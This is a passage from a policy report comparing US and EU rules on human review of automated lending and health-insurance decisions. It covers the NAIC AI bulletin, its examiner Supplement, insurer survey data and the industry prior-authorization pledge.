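Where they apply, the regulations, unlike Colorado's law, require a business to let people opt out of the automated decision and use another process, unless it provides an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The business must describe the alternative before it starts processing the data. The regulations have no general exception for appeals that are commercially unreasonable, though they exempt some hiring and admissions tools from the opt-out requirement.

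The regulations have large exemptions. They apply only to businesses that meet one of the thresholds in California's privacy law: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing data. They do not cover insurance decisions. The privacy law also excludes personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act regulates, which includes most of what a consumer gives a bank when applying for a loan. As a result, the regulations often won't apply to an ordinary borrower's application, even though they list lending as a covered field.

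### The European comparison

Unlike Colorado's law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender may still automate a refusal if that is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorizes it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the lender relies on contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

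The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the requirement in the same way as California's test, until a German case partly ruled this out. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a bank a score for a customer, and the bank refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline and argued that it had supplied information to the bank, which made the decision.

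The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, neither company would have to answer for the score, because the bureau would deny making a decision and the bank would not know how the bureau had calculated it. The court did not say how heavily the lender must rely on the score. Colorado's presumption deals with a similar problem but makes the lender responsible for the review, whereas the SCHUFA ruling places duties on the company that produced the score.

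The EU's new consumer credit law, Directive 2023/2225, avoids the argument over what counts as a "solely" automated decision. National rules under it, which apply from 20 November 2026, must give consumers the right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects an application, it must tell the consumer about the automated processing and how to contest the outcome. The directive does not cover mortgages or, in general, loans above €100,000.

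| | Colorado | California | GDPR Article 22 | Directive 2023/2225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the right | Software materially influences an adverse decision | Software decides without human involvement | A decision, or a score that a lender draws on strongly, is solely automated | A credit assessment involves automated processing |
| What the person can get | Human review, if commercially reasonable | An opt-out or a human appeal | Human intervention and a chance to contest | An explanation, a hearing and a review |
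| Main gap in credit | Fraud screening | Most bank customers' application data | Decisions with real human involvement | Mortgages and most loans above €100,000 |
| Applies from | January 2027 | January 2027 | May 2018 | November 2026 |

If the car buyer lived in Germany, her lender could not refuse a review because of its cost, and it would have to provide one even if an underwriter had studied her file before rejecting her application. But the directive does not specify what training the reviewer needs, whether the reviewer must read the payslips, or how many days the review may take. Colorado's act and rules specify all three, but a lender there does not have to provide a review if it can show that one would be unreasonable.

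## What insurance regulators ask firms to document

Most insurers are exempt from Colorado's new duty to offer human review because a separate state law already covers their use of outside data and models. That law is typical of how insurance regulators approach AI. Unless a statute reserves a decision for a clinician, regulators mostly let insurers choose where to involve people in the process. In return, they expect insurers to test their software, document how they control it, and keep records that examiners can inspect.

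### A bulletin with no legal force of its own

The NAIC brings together the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories. It cannot make law, but it drafts model laws, which take effect only if a state legislature passes them, and model bulletins, which a state's insurance commissioner can issue without the legislature. NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023) is a model bulletin with blanks for the state's name and statutes. Wisconsin OCI's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), from that state's insurance regulator, follows it closely.

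The bulletin binds insurers only through laws they already have to obey. It cites state laws on unfair trade practices, claims settlement, corporate governance disclosure, and property and casualty rates. It also cites the laws that authorize market conduct examinations, in which regulators review how an insurer treats its customers. Most states, for example, prohibit an insurer from refusing to pay a claim without a reasonable investigation. If an insurer's AI agent refuses claims without one, the insurer has broken that law regardless of the bulletin.

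An insurer probably does not break the law merely by having no written AI policy. But without one, it will have trouble showing an examiner that its decisions are not "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", which is the bulletin's summary of the minimum legal standard.

By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to a list from the NAIC (2026). KFF's figure of 25 matches if it includes the District. The NAIC lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately as having their own insurance rules or guidance. Florida is in neither group, so none of the four most populous states has adopted the bulletin.

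### The written program

Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written AI systems program ("AIS Program") covering software that makes or supports regulated decisions. Senior managers who answer to the board should run it. The program should cover every stage of a system's life, from design to retirement, whether the insurer built or bought it, and include a way of telling customers that AI is in use.

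The governance part should define who has authority over what, how independent the decision-makers are at each stage, when staff must escalate a problem, and how the insurer trains and supervises them. The risk controls should include an inventory of predictive models, checks on data quality and bias, and "constraints and controls on automation". For example, an AI agent that handles prior authorization might be able to approve requests but have no access to the function that sends denial letters.

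The bulletin lets insurers choose their own tests. It mentions comparing a model's performance with expert review as one method. A health plan could have physicians decide a sample of requests without seeing the agent's recommendations, then compare the two sets of answers. Insurers should also watch for model drift, the decline in accuracy when new cases stop resembling those the model learned from.

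Insurers should investigate a vendor before relying on its software or data. "Where appropriate and available", the contract should give the insurer audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. The qualifier matters because a small insurer may have little power to win such terms from a large technology company. The insurer remains responsible for the decision with or without these terms.

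The bulletin lists the records an examiner may request, including the AIS Program, training materials, the model inventory, the origin of the data, test results, vendor contracts and the insurer's checks on whether staff follow its policies. An examiner can ask about a particular model even if the insurer has no AIS Program or has one that omits that model.

### Human involvement as one factor among five

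The bulletin does not require a person to make or review a decision. It lists "the extent to which humans are involved in the final decision-making process" as one of five factors that determine how strong an insurer's controls should be. The other four are the kind of decision, the type and degree of possible harm to the consumer, how well the insurer can explain the outcome, and how much it relies on outside data and models.

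An insurer that lets software refuse life insurance applications on its own can follow the bulletin if it has strong controls on the software. An insurer that has an underwriter check each refusal could justify lighter controls, but these make sense only if the underwriter catches errors. Because the bulletin leaves the assessment of risk to the insurer, the insurer may assume that the underwriter catches them.

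The NAIC also wrote that its goal "is not to prescribe specific practices" or specific documents, and that insurers may show compliance in other ways. This flexibility suits a small insurer with a single purchased model, but it also makes it hard for an examiner to call any program inadequate.

### The Supplement and its four exhibits

An NAIC working group wrote the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, originally called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to give examiners a common set of questions. The supplement is optional, and examiners can cut or adapt the questions. The description below is based on version 5.0, the draft of late August 2026, which appears in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

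In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each area of its business, including prior authorization and utilization review, and how many it introduced recently. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers and those with a material financial impact, and separates generative and agentic models from other kinds. The examiner can request an inventory that describes each model and rates its risk.

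The main questions about autonomy are in Exhibit B, which covers the AIS Program. Examiners ask how the company assesses the "autonomy, reversibility, and reporting impact risk of AI Systems". For systems with a direct impact on consumers, they also ask:

- "whether there is a human in the loop"
- whether the system handles a high volume of transactions
- "how any exceptions or errors are found and resolved"
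- "whether there were any staffing reductions as part of the AI System implementation"

The last question covers both volume and staffing, so an examiner can estimate how much time reviewers have for each file. If a health plan installs an agent and halves its team of physicians, a human may still review the decisions, but each physician has twice as many files to read.

In Exhibit C, regulators ask for details of individual high-risk models, such as their limitations, how the insurer tested them and the date of the last test. The insurer must also say whether the model automates a decision without human intervention, augments it by suggesting an answer to a person, or supports it by providing information only. An agent that only summarizes a patient's file would count as support, even though its summary can influence the reviewer.

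Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, including medical information, income, job history, voice analysis and social media. For each type, regulators ask where the insurer got the data and how the model uses it.

Under the draft, insurers would rate inherent risk, the risk before any controls. An insurer therefore couldn't use a physician's review of the output to justify rating its prior-authorization agent as low-risk. This corrects a weakness in the bulletin, under which having a human reviewer can reduce the scrutiny that would show whether the review is effective. But the draft defines inherent risk as "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting", wording borrowed from financial examinations that poorly fits harms such as a patient going without a scan.

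The consumer impact columns in Exhibit A may also miss simple software, because they count only AI models and the draft defines a model as something that learns from data. A plan that uses an if-then program to recommend denials could report one AI system and no models. Examiners would have to ask a further question to learn about every automated denial of the kind that California's statute covers.

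### The 2026 pilot

Twelve states tested the Supplement from March to September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. The states met almost weekly to compare experiences. Before the pilot began, regulators expected ten insurance companies to take part, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Ten companies are enough to show which questions confuse people but too few to establish how the whole industry uses AI.

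Version 5.0 incorporated the first round of feedback. It added definitions of agentic AI and direct consumer impact, an explicit request for the model inventory, and a question about how the insurer makes its models explainable. It also added or expanded guidance on what to report about consumer-facing systems, including the human in the loop and the staffing cuts.

The schedule allowed 30 days of public comment on version 5.0 and 14 days on version 6.0, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The working group would then consider version 7.0 for adoption at the Fall National Meeting, which NAIC's *Events & Meetings* lists for 14–17 November in Dallas. It is unclear whether the group adopted a final version there. An insurer preparing its answers should confirm which version its state uses, especially since each state can change the questions.

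### Two sets of answers about one agent

Suppose a health insurer's AI agent handles 40,000 prior-authorization requests a month. It approves 36,000 by itself and sends the other 4,000 to physicians with a recommendation to deny. An examiner picks the agent from the insurer's inventory and asks about it. The answers and figures below are invented.

| Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
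| Is there a human in the loop? | Yes, always. | Not for the 36,000 approvals. Twenty physicians decide the other 4,000, about ten each per working day, after reading the patient's records. Last month they approved 600 of them. |
| How autonomous is it, and can the insurer reverse its actions? | The agent only makes recommendations. | It can issue approvals but not denials. We honour an approval even if it was a mistake. A patient can win an appeal against a denial but can't recover the lost weeks. |
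| How does the insurer find and fix errors? | We have received few complaints. | A second physician rechecks 200 denials a month. In May she found nine mistakes, mostly from scans that the agent misread. We reopened those cases, and poor scans now go straight to a physician. |
| Did it cut staff? | The agent has made us more efficient. | We cut 12 nurses who handled routine approvals. We kept all 20 physicians, and their caseload has not risen. |
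| How did it test the agent? | The vendor validated it. | We ran it on 2,000 of our own past requests before launch, and we repeat the test after every vendor update. |

An insurer might give the poor answers in good faith. The first two are wrong because the agent approves 90% of requests with no person involved. The others may be true, but an examiner can't check them or learn much from them. For instance, a low number of complaints is weak evidence when few patients appeal.

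The 600 approvals in the first good answer show that a physician can disagree with the agent and sometimes does, though they don't prove that the physicians were right about the other 3,400. An analyst from the rating agency AM Best told the working group to look for this sort of example. In the good answer on staffing, the insurer discloses a cut it might prefer not to mention and gives the examiner the figure that matters, the caseload of the people who decide denials.

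None of Exhibit C's three labels fully describes this agent, because it automates approvals and augments human decisions on denials. A careful insurer would report both uses, not only the one with the milder label.

A vague answer does not violate the Supplement, which creates no new duties. But examiners use the responses to plan the rest of their work, so they are likely to follow up a vague answer with more questions. Vagueness could also matter under other laws, such as Arizona's, which requires a medical director to review each denial individually. For an insurer operating there, a record of who read what is the best evidence of compliance.

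State insurance regulators' questions don't protect everyone the agent affects. An insurer may use the same agent for self-funded employer plans, which these regulators do not supervise. States still oversee the solvency of Medicare Advantage plans, so a regulator could plausibly ask about the agent's financial risks, but probably could not dictate who must sign a denial.

### Firmer rules in Colorado and New York

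A 2021 Colorado statute, SB 21-169, prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or certain other traits. The state's insurance division then wrote Regulation 10-1-1, which sets binding rules for how insurers govern such data and the models that use it. The NAIC dates the regulation to November 2023 and its amendments to 15 October 2025. The regulation first covered only life insurers, and the amendments extended it to car insurers and health plans.

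Much of Colorado's rule resembles the bulletin. Both cover board oversight, a committee drawn from several departments, an up-to-date inventory, control of vendors and documented testing for unfair discrimination. These measures are only advisory in states that have just the bulletin, but Colorado insurers must take them and report on them to the division without waiting for an examiner to ask.

The regulation is of limited use in disputes over care because it focuses on external data. This is information such as credit scores, purchasing habits or court records that an insurer might use to estimate a customer's risk. An agent that compares a doctor's notes with the plan's coverage criteria uses little or no external data and may fall outside the regulation. HB 26-1139, the clinician-review act, is the more important Colorado law for that agent.

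New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, covers underwriting and pricing. It is guidance, but it addresses discrimination much more specifically than the bulletin does. An insurer should first test whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should determine whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect, and then look for a less discriminatory way to achieve the same purpose. The letter suggests statistical measures for the first step, including a comparison of approval rates between groups. It also says that an insurer can't excuse itself by citing a vendor's assurance that a model is fair.

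New York's guidance says insurers should give applicants they turn down the specific reasons and tell them what external data contributed to those reasons. This is close to the federal duty on lenders. Like the Colorado regulation, the guidance applies to underwriting and pricing but not to coverage decisions, so it offers little to a patient whose plan refuses to pay for a scan.

Both approaches test outcomes across many customers, so they can show, for example, that a life insurer's model rejects applicants from certain postcodes far more often than their death rates justify.

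### The industry's objections and the regulators' changes

Trade groups have contested regulators' AI guidance from the start. In 2023 they objected to the word "bias" in the NAIC's AI bulletin because the legal standard for insurers is unfair discrimination. Regulators considered replacing the word but kept it, according to AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving 'Bias' in Text* (2023). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was more supportive of the bulletin's basic approach and told the NAIC that enforcing existing law was "paramount".

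In a July 2026 letter published by the NAIC, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) argued that the Supplement's definition of an AI system was broad enough to include ordinary pricing formulas. It wanted regulators to exclude generalized linear models, a long-established statistical technique in which the effect of each factor is visible. ACLI cited European insurance regulators' finding that the risks of these models come mainly from governance and business practices, not from their design.

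That finding is an odd reason to exclude the models, because most of the Supplement consists of questions about governance. Regulators kept the models in version 5.0 but put them in separate columns, so an examiner who isn't interested in them can skip those columns. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the change in September as a broadening of the pilot.

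ACLI also wanted Exhibit D removed, which it considers burdensome and of little value to regulators. In comments on an earlier version, it suggested that the NAIC leave those questions to its privacy working group. The NAIC kept the exhibit, though examiners may tailor it to the type of insurance. ACLI had more success with Exhibit A. Version 4.0, which the states used in the pilot, included questions about AI in legal and compliance work and in services for insurance agents. The NAIC removed both topics in version 5.0.

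The complaint about duplication is the most persuasive, because a national insurer could face similar questionnaires from a dozen states, each with its own changes. Under the version 5.0 draft, an insurer can point to an earlier submission in any state, and the examiner "may accept" it if it is still current, but does not have to. The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) supported a consistent tool partly because it would benefit insurers as well as regulators, but letting states rewrite the questions reduces that benefit.

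Some earlier changes also favoured the industry. In a marked-up draft from the NAIC, the original text required insurers to demonstrate "adequate" oversight of their AI. The revised text calls for "appropriate risk-based" oversight, which gives an insurer more room to argue that a system it considers low-risk needs little oversight.

### The case for binding rules

Consumer advocates, by contrast, worry that the guidance is too weak. While regulators were writing the bulletin, the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, argued that it focused on insurers' internal processes instead of requiring them to test results for unfair discrimination. The final text partly supports this criticism, since regulators only "encourage" insurers to test for errors and bias. An insurer could have a committee, an inventory and a training course and still not know whether its model treats one group worse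 than another.

The Supplement only partly addresses the criticism. Examiners can now ask for test results, but the insurer sets the criteria for high risk and may also be allowed to set the threshold for materiality. The insurer's answers are confidential, which probably makes insurers more candid, but a patient who suspects that software denied coverage for her scan can't read what her insurer told the regulator about it.

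Regulators' main reply, given in the bulletin, is that existing law already prohibits arbitrary and unfairly discriminatory decisions, whatever tool the insurer used. This is convincing where a regulator has the staff and expertise to find violations. It is less convincing for an automated agent that makes thousands of decisions a day, because a small error rate can affect many people before anyone files a complaint.

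The NAIC has considered going further by drafting a model law on insurers' use of AI. In May 2025 the working group asked whether states need uniform statutory requirements, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Update on NAIC's Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers* (2025). That summer it postponed the question of a model law to a later meeting and continued with the evaluation tool, as Mayer Brown reported. Even if the NAIC completed a model law, each state's legislature would have to pass it before it applied there.

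Individual states are already acting. California's insurance department began asking insurers in November 2026 how they use AI, and it plans a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (2026) reports that in early December, Connecticut proposed that insurers continually test the AI they use in underwriting and claims and have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. Such mechanisms differ from having a person approve an AI agent's decisions, and they could suit work that moves too fast for anyone to check case by case. Connecticut had adopted the NAIC bulletin in February 2024 and taken part in the pilot before it proposed these firmer requirements.

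## Where firms put people in the process

An insurer can truthfully tell an examiner that it has a human in the loop whether a physician decides every denial or one employee rereads fifty finished cases a month. Most processes use one or more of four arrangements, which differ in which cases a person reviews and whether the review happens before the decision takes effect.

### Four arrangements

Health plans commonly let software approve the clear requests and send the rest to clinicians. Most patients get a fast answer, and clinicians can spend their time on cases that need judgement. Legal requirements for a human decision encourage this arrangement, because approval is the only medical-necessity outcome that plans can leave entirely to software. But clinicians see only the requests that software did not approve, so they may start to assume that every request is doubtful.

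A firm can instead have software make a recommendation on every case and a person sign every decision. This suits a lender that makes a few dozen large business loans a month, since each mistake is expensive and an underwriter has time to study each file. Sole-basis clauses allow this arrangement if the person who signs makes her own judgement. In Colorado and California, the arrangement can also put a lender outside the new rules on automated decisions if the underwriter does enough independent analysis. The laws on denials don't require anyone to sign approvals, so a health plan that has people sign them does so by choice.

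If software decides and people handle appeals, the firm spends staff time only on customers who think the decision was wrong, and those customers often bring new information. No person reviews a decision that the customer doesn't appeal. This arrangement matches the review on request that Colorado will require of most lenders, and it might also satisfy the "full and fair" standard for self-funded plans.

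Auditing a sample of finished cases fits the duty to govern and document. Under the NAIC bulletin, for example, a car insurer could let software price its policies and have actuaries check a few hundred quotes a month. An audit can reveal a pattern that no single file shows, but it helps a particular customer only if the firm reopens her case. Health plans that automate approvals also need audits, because otherwise no clinician reviews those cases.

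### How many clinicians each arrangement needs

Suppose a health plan receives 10,000 prior-authorization requests a week. Its software approves 80% of them automatically and sends the other 2,000 to clinicians. The table shows the staff time each arrangement requires at 12 minutes per case and at two. All the figures are invented, including the assumptions that one in ten refused patients appeals and that auditors check 2% of cases.

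| Arrangement | Cases a person reads each week | Hours at 12 minutes | Hours at 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves 8,000, clinicians decide the rest | 2,000 | 400 | 67 |
| Software recommends, a person signs everything | 10,000 | 2,000 | 333 |
| Software decides, people handle appeals from 2,000 refusals | 200 | 40 | 7 |
| Software decides, people audit a sample | 200 | 40 | 7 |

If each clinician does 35 hours of casework a week, the first arrangement needs 11 to 12 clinicians when a review takes 12 minutes and two when it takes 2 minutes. The plan could describe its process to a regulator in the same words either way. At $150 an hour, the longer reviews, in which clinicians read the patient's records as well as the software's summary, cost $50,000 more a week, or about $2.6 million a year.

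Having a person sign every case can be the least protective arrangement. Signing 10,000 cases at two minutes each takes 333 hours, close to the 400 hours needed to decide 2,000 cases at 12 minutes each. For similar money, a health plan that had clinicians sign everything would give each patient at risk of a denial a sixth of the attention and spend most of its clinicians' time on requests that nobody disputes.

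The plan also can't assume that better software will reduce its clinicians' work in proportion to their caseload. If half of the 2,000 weekly cases are fairly easy and take six minutes each, and the rest take 18, the clinicians need 400 hours a week. If better software then approves the easy cases, the clinicians have half as many cases but still need 300 hours. A manager who cut the team in half would leave them 200 hours, or 12 minutes for each case that needs 18.

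Appeals and random audits cost the same here, but they find different mistakes. Appeals come from people who understood the denial letter and had the energy to dispute it. A random audit also includes people who did not appeal, so it gives a better estimate of how often the software is wrong, even though it covers very few of the affected patients.

### What health insurers told regulators

The most detailed evidence on insurers' practice comes from the NAIC survey behind the 84% figure. Regulators sent it to large health insurers in October 2024, with answers due by 22 January 2025. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memo by Humphreys (2025), then Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, reports how many companies were using AI to review prior authorizations, planning to use it, or exploring its use.

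| Type of coverage | Companies that sell it | AI to review for approval | AI to review for denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small employer | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Large employer | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Student | 18 | 14 | 2 |

These counts overstate actual use. According to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, only 29 of the 52 companies in the individual market had put AI for approvals into production, and four of the nine had done so for denials. The report's summary still states that 12% of companies "use AI for denying prior authorizations". The 8–12% range that the National Health Law Program cites matches the table's last column, so it also seems to include companies that were only exploring the idea.

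The written answers repeatedly describe the first arrangement. One company wrote that its model could approve a request or send it for normal human review but was not meant to deny one. Several said that their vendors could automate approvals only. Another described software from Cohere that learns from past requests reviewed by clinicians. The software estimates the probability that a new request is medically necessary and approves the request if that probability passes a set threshold. A score below the threshold means that the estimated probability was too low for automatic approval, not that the request failed a medical test.

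Regulators also asked companies to divide their AI processes among automation, augmentation and support, the same labels the NAIC Supplement uses. Of 84 companies, 54 put automation at zero, 21 put it at 5%, and two put it at 75%. These shares cover everything from marketing to fraud detection, so they are weak evidence about coverage decisions. One respondent called the question "very poorly worded" and asked whether it meant the number of decisions or their impact. The complaint is fair because a plan that automates a million reminders and no denials would report a high share.

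In the same survey, 59 companies said they audit their AI models and 25 said they don't. An audit of a model may involve only statistics, so the 59 do not necessarily have clinicians reread finished cases.

The survey has other limits. It excludes Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and self-funded plans, which together cover far more people than the insured plans it includes. Its definition of AI leaves out fixed scorecards, so a company could automate many decisions with simple rules and report none of them. Some answers are inconsistent. One table lists 18 companies with AI in production for prior authorization in any market, fewer than the 29 that reported using it for approvals in the individual market alone. The answers are also nearly two years old, a long time for this technology. However, the states agreed not to use the responses to judge companies' legal compliance, which gave companies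 less reason to hide automated denials.

### The insurers' pledge

About 60 plans and insurance groups, including UnitedHealthcare, Cigna, Humana and Aetna, have committed to have a licensed and qualified clinician review every prior-authorization denial based on medical necessity. *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a progress report to state regulators from the trade associations AHIP (health insurers generally) and BCBSA (Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies), gives the current wording of this pledge, which insurers made in June 2025. The pledge covers "all coverage types", so it extends to self-funded plans.

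The associations give this commitment the heading "AI Limited to Approvals", but the text requires only that a clinician review denials, as the Medicare Advantage rule does. The commitment also doesn't cover refusals to pay after treatment. KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026) describes a New York woman whose insurer approved weeks of inpatient addiction treatment and later refused to pay, leaving her with a bill for more than $12,000.

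A separate commitment should increase automation. By 2027, signatories are to issue at least 80% of prior-authorization approvals in real time when doctors submit requests electronically with the necessary records. A plan that approves 9,000 of 10,000 such requests would have to approve at least 7,200 of them immediately, which is hardly possible without software. Insurers set no speed target for denials, so the pledge as a whole, like the survey answers, suggests that they will automate approvals more than denials.

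There is little evidence on whether insurers have kept the promise about clinicians. The main progress figure, an 11% reduction in prior authorizations (6.5 million fewer), measures how often plans require approval, not who decides. The update did not give the current share of real-time approvals or show whether denials had fallen, according to Health Exec's *Insurance industry boasts 11% reduction in prior authorizations since 2025 reform rollout*. CMS's administrator, Mehmet Oz, had suggested that public dashboards were coming, but none existed a year later, according to KFF Health News. Eight signatories had not joined an April 2026 agreement on shared technical standards, though one of them, EmblemHealth, said after a reporter's questions that it would.

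The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* criticizes the insurers' pledge for not requiring plans to disclose who makes each decision. A patient whose insurer signed the pledge therefore can't check whether a clinician reviewed her denial, unless a law such as California's requires the insurer to name the clinician.

### Automated lending

Lenders are more open about automation, at least when it leads to a loan. More than 100 banks and credit unions lend through Upstart's marketplace with the help of its models. Upstart says that more than 90% of these loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. The share was 91% in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*.

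That percentage counts only loans made, not applicants refused. It probably overstates the share of applicants who go through without a manual check. If Upstart asks an applicant for a payslip for an employee to review, she may give up or borrow elsewhere, and her application won't be counted. The words "by Upstart" also don't specify what staff at the partner bank do. Upstart's whole business is automated lending, so its figure doesn't represent a typical bank or credit union, but it shows that a large lending operation can run this way under current law.

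### AI agents in late 2026

According to the NAIC's minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told state regulators in August 2026 that insurers' use of agentic AI was still mostly in early pilots, partly because companies worried about operational and regulatory problems. Most of the deployments he saw were in lower-stakes roles, such as answering common questions or helping with research.

When Imsirovic asked companies how they governed their AI, their most consistent answer was that a human is in the loop. Iowa's insurance commissioner asked him whether companies were putting this into written procedures. He replied that he heard it mostly in conversation and had not seen much documentation. AM Best has no formal process for collecting this information, so companies may have procedures that they never showed him. But insurers want to impress rating agencies, so any with good evidence of human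 oversight would have had a reason to show it.

He also suggested that a person's role should depend on the stakes and the agent's freedom to act. If software prepares a claim summary for an adjuster, the adjuster needs enough time, information and authority to question it. If an agent makes routine policy changes by itself, the insurer needs clear limits, a log of each action and a way to reverse mistakes. An agent that pays claims or makes underwriting decisions needs all of this and a person who can override it. Within one process, an agent might look up information freely but need approval before changing someone's coverage.

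In his account, many companies arrive at their arrangement without choosing it. A pilot project succeeds, more employees start using the tool, and the company notices only later that nobody redesigned the process around it. A physician's role can change in the same way. She may begin by checking an experimental tool's suggestions against the file and, a year later, be approving them quickly on the assumption that they are right.

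The tools for more autonomous work already exist. Imsirovic described a review of more than 177,000 agent tools by Britain's AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers that let agents make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures are not specific to insurance, but they suggest that insurers are holding back for reasons other than a lack of technology.

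*Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported on 4 December that Humana and Ochsner, a Louisiana hospital system, are using AI to largely automate prior-authorization requests. The software works inside Ochsner's medical records and its workflow for those requests, and Humana is talking to other hospital systems that want it. Because Humana signed the pledge, a clinician should still review any medical-necessity denial. There may also be fewer denials to review if the software gathers better evidence before anyone submits a request.

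Insurers also use AI before anyone requests coverage. Sun Life uses a vendor's software to identify members with cancer and other costly conditions and connect them to clinical trials "before high-cost claims escalate", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026). Steering a patient towards a trial may affect her treatment more than a decision about whether to cover a scan, but a rule that only clinicians can deny coverage would not apply, because no coverage is denied.

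### How far the law explains the pattern

Health insurers say they automate only approvals, while in consumer credit, Upstart automates nine loans in ten. On its face, this contrast suggests that firms use human reviewers where the law requires them.

Upstart's figure, however, counts only approvals, so it does not measure the same thing as the insurers' figures. A health plan could publish the same number if its software issued 91% of its approvals and its physicians decided every denial. A valid comparison would need the share of refusals that software issues alone, which neither the insurers' survey nor Upstart's disclosures include.

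Health plans would also probably use more people than lenders even if the same law applied to both. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, so it can test its model against what happened. A plan that refuses a scan seldom learns whether the scan would have helped. Loan applications are mostly numbers, whereas a Medicare official quoted by KFF Health News estimated that in mid-2025 more than half of prior authorizations were still going through by paper, phone or fax. An applicant refused by one lender can try another the same day, while a patient usually can't change insurers until the next enrolment period.

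The recent AI statutes cannot be the main cause, because most took effect after January 2025, by which time insurers had already told regulators that they used AI far more for approvals than for denials. In May 2025, a month before the pledge, Motter (2025), in *AI & Health Insurance*, told state legislators on AHIP's behalf that plans did not use automated algorithms to deny requests on clinical grounds. The associations now say that the pledge "reflects existing practices". Motter's statement is hard to reconcile with the four companies that had AI for denials in production, unless their software only recommended a denial and a person then decided.

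A practice that predates the AI laws may still result partly from earlier clinician-review laws. Insurers that built their departments around those earlier laws would already have had clinicians in place when AI arrived. They may also use the same process for self-funded plans, which state law does not cover, because running a second process would cost more than it would save. If so, state law also affects people in self-funded plans, and comparing those plans with state-regulated ones would understate its effect.

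One case from the self-funded market suggests that the rules matter, because not every firm keeps clinician review where state law is absent. In the Labor Department's case over bulk automated denials, a large third-party administrator allegedly did not evaluate medical necessity individually, according to KFF. The case ended in a settlement that created a fund to compensate enrollees. This evidence is limited because it involves only one administrator and claims for care that patients had already received. Voluntary action in the self-funded market is recent. Amazon, Google, Meta and two other employers agreed in October 2026 to reform prior authorization in their self-funded plans, according to *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026).

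Cost explains why plans automate approvals first, but not why they still have people review denials. In the staffing example, reviewing all 10,000 requests for 12 minutes each would take 2,000 hours a week. Automating the approvals would save 1,600 of those hours, so a plan would start there whatever the law required. Automating the denials would save the other 400 hours, and a plan generally keeps the money it doesn't spend on care.

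Model error is a better explanation for why the software stops short of denying a request and passes it to a person. If the software finds six weeks of physiotherapy in a patient's notes, it has a reason to approve the scan. If it finds none, the patient may have had no physiotherapy, or the fax may have been unreadable, or her therapist may have used an unusual abbreviation. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, and a clinician can call to check. This reason will weaken as records become electronic and models read them better. Medicare's WISeR pilot provides little evidence about model error so far, because the failures CMS documented were mostly in portals and letters.

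Insurers also have reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Patients have sued over denials they attribute to algorithms, and a named physician who read the file is a useful witness for the insurer. Reputation clearly contributed to the pledge, which Oz described as a response to public anger after the 2024 killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. He spoke of "violence in the streets over these issues". However, a company that cares mainly about its reputation only needs to be able to say that a clinician reviewed the denial, and a two-minute review is enough for that.

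The most plausible explanation is that insurers automated approvals first because of cost, and that older clinician-review laws, model error and fear of lawsuits kept most of them from automating denials. The evidence does not show how much each factor mattered. The newer AI statutes may matter more from now on, because they will still require a clinician when software is accurate enough that a plan would otherwise stop using one. Federal law sets no such limit in credit, and a lender that keeps underwriters on ordinary loans does so because it finds them useful.

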